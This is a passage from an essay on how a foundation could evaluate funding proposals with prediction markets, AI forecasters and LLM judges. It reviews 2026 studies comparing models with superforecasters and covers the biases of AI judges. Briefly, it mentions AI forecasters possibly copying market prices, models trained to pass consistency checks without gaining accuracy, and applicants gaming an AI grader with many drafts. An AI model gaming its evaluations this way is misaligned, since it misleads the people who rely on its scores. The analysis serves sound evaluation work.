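A foundation is better placed than a government to use these markets, especially for D. It could list a hundred possible projects, such as early-warning laboratories in particular districts, and open a market on how many days sooner each would detect the winter's influenza. It would then pick five at random, fund them whatever their price, and settle the bets on them by comparing their districts with districts that have no laboratory. The prices of the other 95 would show where traders expect the money to help most, and the foundation could act on them without biasing the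 bets. No similar test is possible for L, because the world can adopt it only once. Its supporters would do better to run ordinary markets on events along the way, such as which governments will have let inspectors into their data centres by 2030.

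## Can AI systems grade strategy proposals?

A market on D's hundred projects needs traders, and a panel needs experts with time to spare. Language models are far cheaper. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* reports that the organisation, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, spends about $1,700 on each paper, while running a model over the same paper costs a few dollars.

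A foundation could use a model as a forecaster or as a judge. As a forecaster, the model gives probabilities, such as the chance that forty governments sign L by 2028, and anyone can check its record as such questions resolve. As a judge, it reads the whole proposal and gives it a mark, which is as hard to check as a human panellist's.

### AI forecasters and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from statistical series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best model, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

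In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, earlier than expected. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches the news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The test therefore found no significant difference, but this is weaker than evidence that none exists. The institute also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its statistical method for linking old and new questions becomes less reliable with time.

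Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay the same. The superforecasters also worked largely alone in 2024, although teams usually beat individuals. The more serious complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

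*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none beat it after a correction for multiple testing. This was a hard standard because the market price used was from the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also did no better than submitting the older price unchanged.

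The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026. The score is 100 × (1 − √Brier), adjusted for difficulty, so higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the question, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

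The superforecasters also saw the price, and both they and Cassi seem to have added information beyond it. Each beat the market in a test without the correction, which Dominus considers fair because others had singled them out beforehand. Dominus notes that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster might reach the same number independently.

This matters for L because no market offers a usable price for its effect on the 2060 catastrophe. Some models can do poorly without a market price, as the 51.5 in the table shows, though those models also had no access to the news.

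### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots so that the bots cannot copy them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the site's spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, using a score on which zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

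The bots scored −1.25, with a plausible range from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 a year earlier. The summer tournament was closer still, at −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but by summer only four did.

These results are more convincing than most earlier claims of parity because they come from a live tournament, where the answers do not exist yet and so cannot leak to the models. The earlier claims rested on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, argues against trusting those claims because the answers may have leaked, the same problem that Vivalt guarded against with trial results.

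The best AI systems forecast the next few months about as well as very good human forecasters. That doesn't qualify them to forecast 2060, just as a good short-term record didn't qualify the people in the existential-risk tournament to do so. But AI does lower the cost of forecasting. The agents in the study described next cost between 14 and 55 cents a question, so a foundation could ask the most expensive one 500 questions about L's first few years for about $275.

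An AI could also suggest better questions. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people can rarely decide what to do from a single probability, because they also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. De Neufville is a forecaster who doubted AI a year earlier and now works with a company that builds AI forecasters. On this view, an AI would be more useful to the foundation for exploring twenty versions of L than for putting one number on L.

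### Promises and motives

Much of L's value depends on whether governments keep their promises, and AI forecasters seem weak at judging this. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of that year. The agents searched a frozen archive of about 16 million web pages, so they couldn't look up what had happened. The best single agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. The researchers also built a system that beat it by 0.011.

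Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the best agent's forecasts, choosing those with the worst scores and those that fell furthest behind the stronger system. They found significant strategic reasoning errors in 24. Some were technical, such as trusting a base rate after the process behind it had changed. In the others, the agent misjudged political and business leaders' incentives or whether they would follow through on a stated position.

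One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike. They were already on a two-week warning strike, and their union's president had said the next stage would be "total". The agent put the chance at 72%. It had read that the union would meet before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. The stronger system's forecast was 30%, based on progress in the talks and the union's usual practice of giving the government several weeks' grace. The union suspended its strike and signed a deal in December.

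The other case was a Brazilian recycling bill that had stalled all year. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house and never considered why the government might want it passed now. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the COP30 climate summit, which Brazil was about to host. The house passed the bill twelve days before the summit opened.

An agent with the same weakness might believe a minister who vows never to leave L, or miss the election that makes leaving attractive. Still, even among these 130 forecasts, the reviewers considered most high quality. The questions also leaned towards politics and policy, so the agent had more chances to misjudge politicians than, say, engineers.

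The stronger system wrote much more about how its own forecast might be wrong. This was among the three most prominent features in 38% of its explanations, compared with 9.5% of the best agent's. The stronger system's explanations followed a fixed format, which may account for part of the difference, but the foundation could ask for a pre-mortem with every forecast.

### Catching contradictions

A foundation can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, as it can with human graders, even if the outcome will never be known. It asks the model several logically related questions and measures how far the answers break the rules of probability. This check suits models well because the foundation can ask each question in a fresh session, where the model has no access to its earlier answers, whereas people remember what they said and adjust.

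Suppose a model gives these answers about L in four separate sessions:

- The chance that governments adopt L is 20%.
- The chance of the 2060 catastrophe if they adopt it is 4%.
- The chance of the catastrophe if they don't is 8%.
- The chance of the catastrophe overall is 10%.

The overall figure has to be the average of the two conditional figures, weighted by the chance of adoption, which is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8, or 7.2%. The model's overall figure differs from this by 2.8 points, which is large compared with the 4-point benefit it attributes to L. The foundation shouldn't rely on that benefit until it knows which of the model's answers is wrong.

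A trader could also earn those 2.8 points for certain by betting against the model at its own odds. The trader sells the model a contract for 10 cents that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. The trader then adds 2 cents and buys two contracts that also pay $1, one on "catastrophe with L" for 4 cents and one on "catastrophe without L" for 8 cents. The model refunds each one if its condition fails. If the catastrophe happens, the winnings cover the $1 the trader owes. After subtracting the added 2 cents, the trader makes 6 cents if governments adopt L and 2 cents if they don't. A small side bet against adoption makes the profit 2.8 cents either way. Measuring every contradiction by its guaranteed profit lets an organiser compare mistakes of different kinds.

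Other checks need no arithmetic. The chance of a catastrophe by 2060 can't be lower than the chance by 2050. Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer. A judge that compares proposals two at a time shouldn't rank L above D, D above a third proposal, and the third above L. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three, on average.

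Passing these checks is only weak evidence that a model is accurate, as it is for a person. For example, a model's forecasts would be consistent if it gave every catastrophe a 1% chance, with or without any policy. A developer could also train a model to pass the checks without making it any more accurate.

### Thirty projects with a known result

Testing an AI judge requires proposals whose results come quickly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects from Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for new products. The projects were still raising money and had started after the models' training ended. GPT-5 reduced each project's page to an anonymous summary of about 500 words.

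Each model then compared the summaries in pairs and predicted which project would raise more. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the researchers ranked the projects by number of wins. A group of 346 managers collectively made the same comparisons. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without using any technology. The researchers published everyone's predictions before the results came in.

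The table compares the rankings with the money the projects raised. The last column shows how much the evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of what the real top five raised. Choosing five projects at random would give about 19%.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
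| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Several other models scored above 0.6. With only 30 projects, the best model's lead over the best investor could conceivably be luck (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers almost certainly isn't. In a second sample of 26 projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, but the same models tended to do well.

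The managers ranked the projects little better than chance but still picked out the biggest earners, because their mistakes were mostly among the mediocre projects. A funder who can afford five projects out of thirty should care more about the last column than the first. Claude models did well on most standard benchmarks but came near the bottom of the models here, so choosing a model by its general reputation wouldn't have worked.

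Judging is easier for Kickstarter projects than it would be for L, because results arrive within weeks and depend on what thousands of strangers want to buy. The study also tested state forecasts of which projects would raise the most, and didn't test whether a grant would have changed anything.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, which introduces a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts strategic questions by how much causal understanding they require. The easiest question is what will happen if a trend continues. The harder ones, in order of difficulty, are what a familiar action would do, what an untried action would do, and what new arrangement could bring about a desired future. The essay predicts that organisations will give AI the tasks on which they can measure its performance, even if those tasks need only shallow reasoning.

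Kickstarter belongs on the lowest step, and the trials whose results Vivalt's models predicted belong on the next. L is at least one step higher, and much of its effect would come from how companies and governments react to it. Csaszar and colleagues say their test leaves out such reactions.

### When the AI agrees with the experts

When outcomes aren't known yet, researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its scores with experts' scores. In an earlier study, Csaszar and others found a correlation of 0.52 between a language model's evaluations of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. Csaszar and colleagues warn that this agreement doesn't show that either was right, because both might share the same biases.

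If the model and the investors were equally good judges with nothing in common except insight, a correlation of 0.52 between them would require each to have a correlation of about 0.72 with the pitches' real quality, since 0.72² is 0.52. But if both liked confident writing, they could agree just as closely without any insight. The Kickstarter investors' scores of 0.04 to 0.45 suggest that matching an expert may not be much of an achievement.

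The Unjournal has begun a similar comparison for economics and policy research relevant to global priorities. Its pilot covered 55 papers, each with at least two human evaluations. GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion. The Unjournal calls the results very preliminary and says that its experts' reviews are not ground truth.

Those correlations may be close to the highest possible. If the human evaluators agreed only as much as typical grant reviewers, with r = 0.2, the average of two scores would have a reliability of 0.33. Even a model that perfectly captured what the humans had in common would then reach a correlation of only 0.58 with that average, the square root of 0.33.

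The disagreements between the AI and human experts may be more useful than the average. The experts placed a paper on regrowing forests at the 50th percentile, while the AI placed it at the 87th, even though it apparently made most of the same criticisms. That overlap is uncertain because a model also matched the criticisms, and in another case it scored two quite different complaints about the cost of materials as a 90% match. A foundation that lets one model check another's work could miss the same kind of mistake.

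### What sways an AI judge

Researchers have documented several ways in which a judge's mark depends on something other than quality. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) collects rough sizes for them, without measuring them itself:

- the order in which the judge reads two answers: 5–15%
- a preference for longer answers: 10–20%
- a preference for answers from the same family of models: 10–25%

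It also reports that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

Newer measurements vary much more. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot answers and found a length bias below 0.011 in every one, where zero means no bias, but it cautions that it used only one set of marking instructions and one way of varying length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five chose it at least 88% of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that assess images as well as text were more sensitive to length than to order, and that they gave their own answers higher marks.

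Not all AI judges favour their own work, either. In *Judging the Judges*, models didn't consistently prefer work from their own family. Labels matter as well as style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that marking a text as the judge's own or another's can bias the verdict in both directions.

Order is the easiest of these to correct. Suppose a judge would choose L over D 55% of the time on merit, and coming first adds 10 points while coming second takes 10 away. The judge chooses L 65% of the time when L comes first and 45% when it comes second. A foundation that only showed L second would conclude that D was better. Averaging the two results cancels the effect of order and gives 55%, which is why the Kickstarter study ran every pair both ways.

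To keep length and style from affecting the grades, the foundation can have each proposal rewritten to the same format and length, with the authors' names removed. But the rewriting might drop a crucial detail, such as how L's inspectors would get into military sites.

Applicants will also adapt to AI grading. If they have access to the model the foundation uses for grading, they can generate 100 drafts of one proposal, identical in substance, and submit the one the model scores highest. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 drafts will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average without being any better. Human panels never faced this problem because applicants couldn't test a hundred drafts on the reviewers before submitting.

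### A hundred copies of one judge

Because models are cheap, a foundation could ask one for a hundred marks instead of seven, which would remove some noise. Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on 200 difficult questions, and for 38% of them some of its forecasts were above 50% and others below. Anyone relying on a single run would sometimes have got the opposite answer by chance.

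Repetition doesn't remove the errors that every copy shares. In the Kickstarter study, most versions of GPT-5 produced rankings with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with one another. Some of that agreement came from being right, since each ranking also had a correlation of about 0.7 with the money raised. If two rankings have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.7 with the truth, the correlation between their errors is roughly

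(0.9 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.41 / 0.51 = 0.80

By the formula for judges with correlated biases, a hundred such versions are worth about 1.25 independent ones.

Mixing models from different companies works better, within limits. The average forecast of four agents, running models from three companies, had a Brier score of 0.125, against 0.130 for the best of them alone. On Kickstarter, combining the two strongest models raised the correlation only from 0.74 to 0.77, which could be chance. Adding weak judges made results worse. Combining the best model with the best investor lowered the correlation to 0.67, and in Metaculus's summer tournament the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The Metaculus review recommends combining three to seven varied runs across model families, and mentions a bot builder who included one model because its errors differed from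 the others'.

Even models from rival companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share its mistakes about treaties. The foundation can test for some shared blind spots by deliberately introducing a flaw. For example, it could give every model L with and without the chapter on inspections and check whether the incomplete copy gets lower marks. If five models from five companies give both copies the same marks, their agreement about L is very weak evidence that the marks are right.
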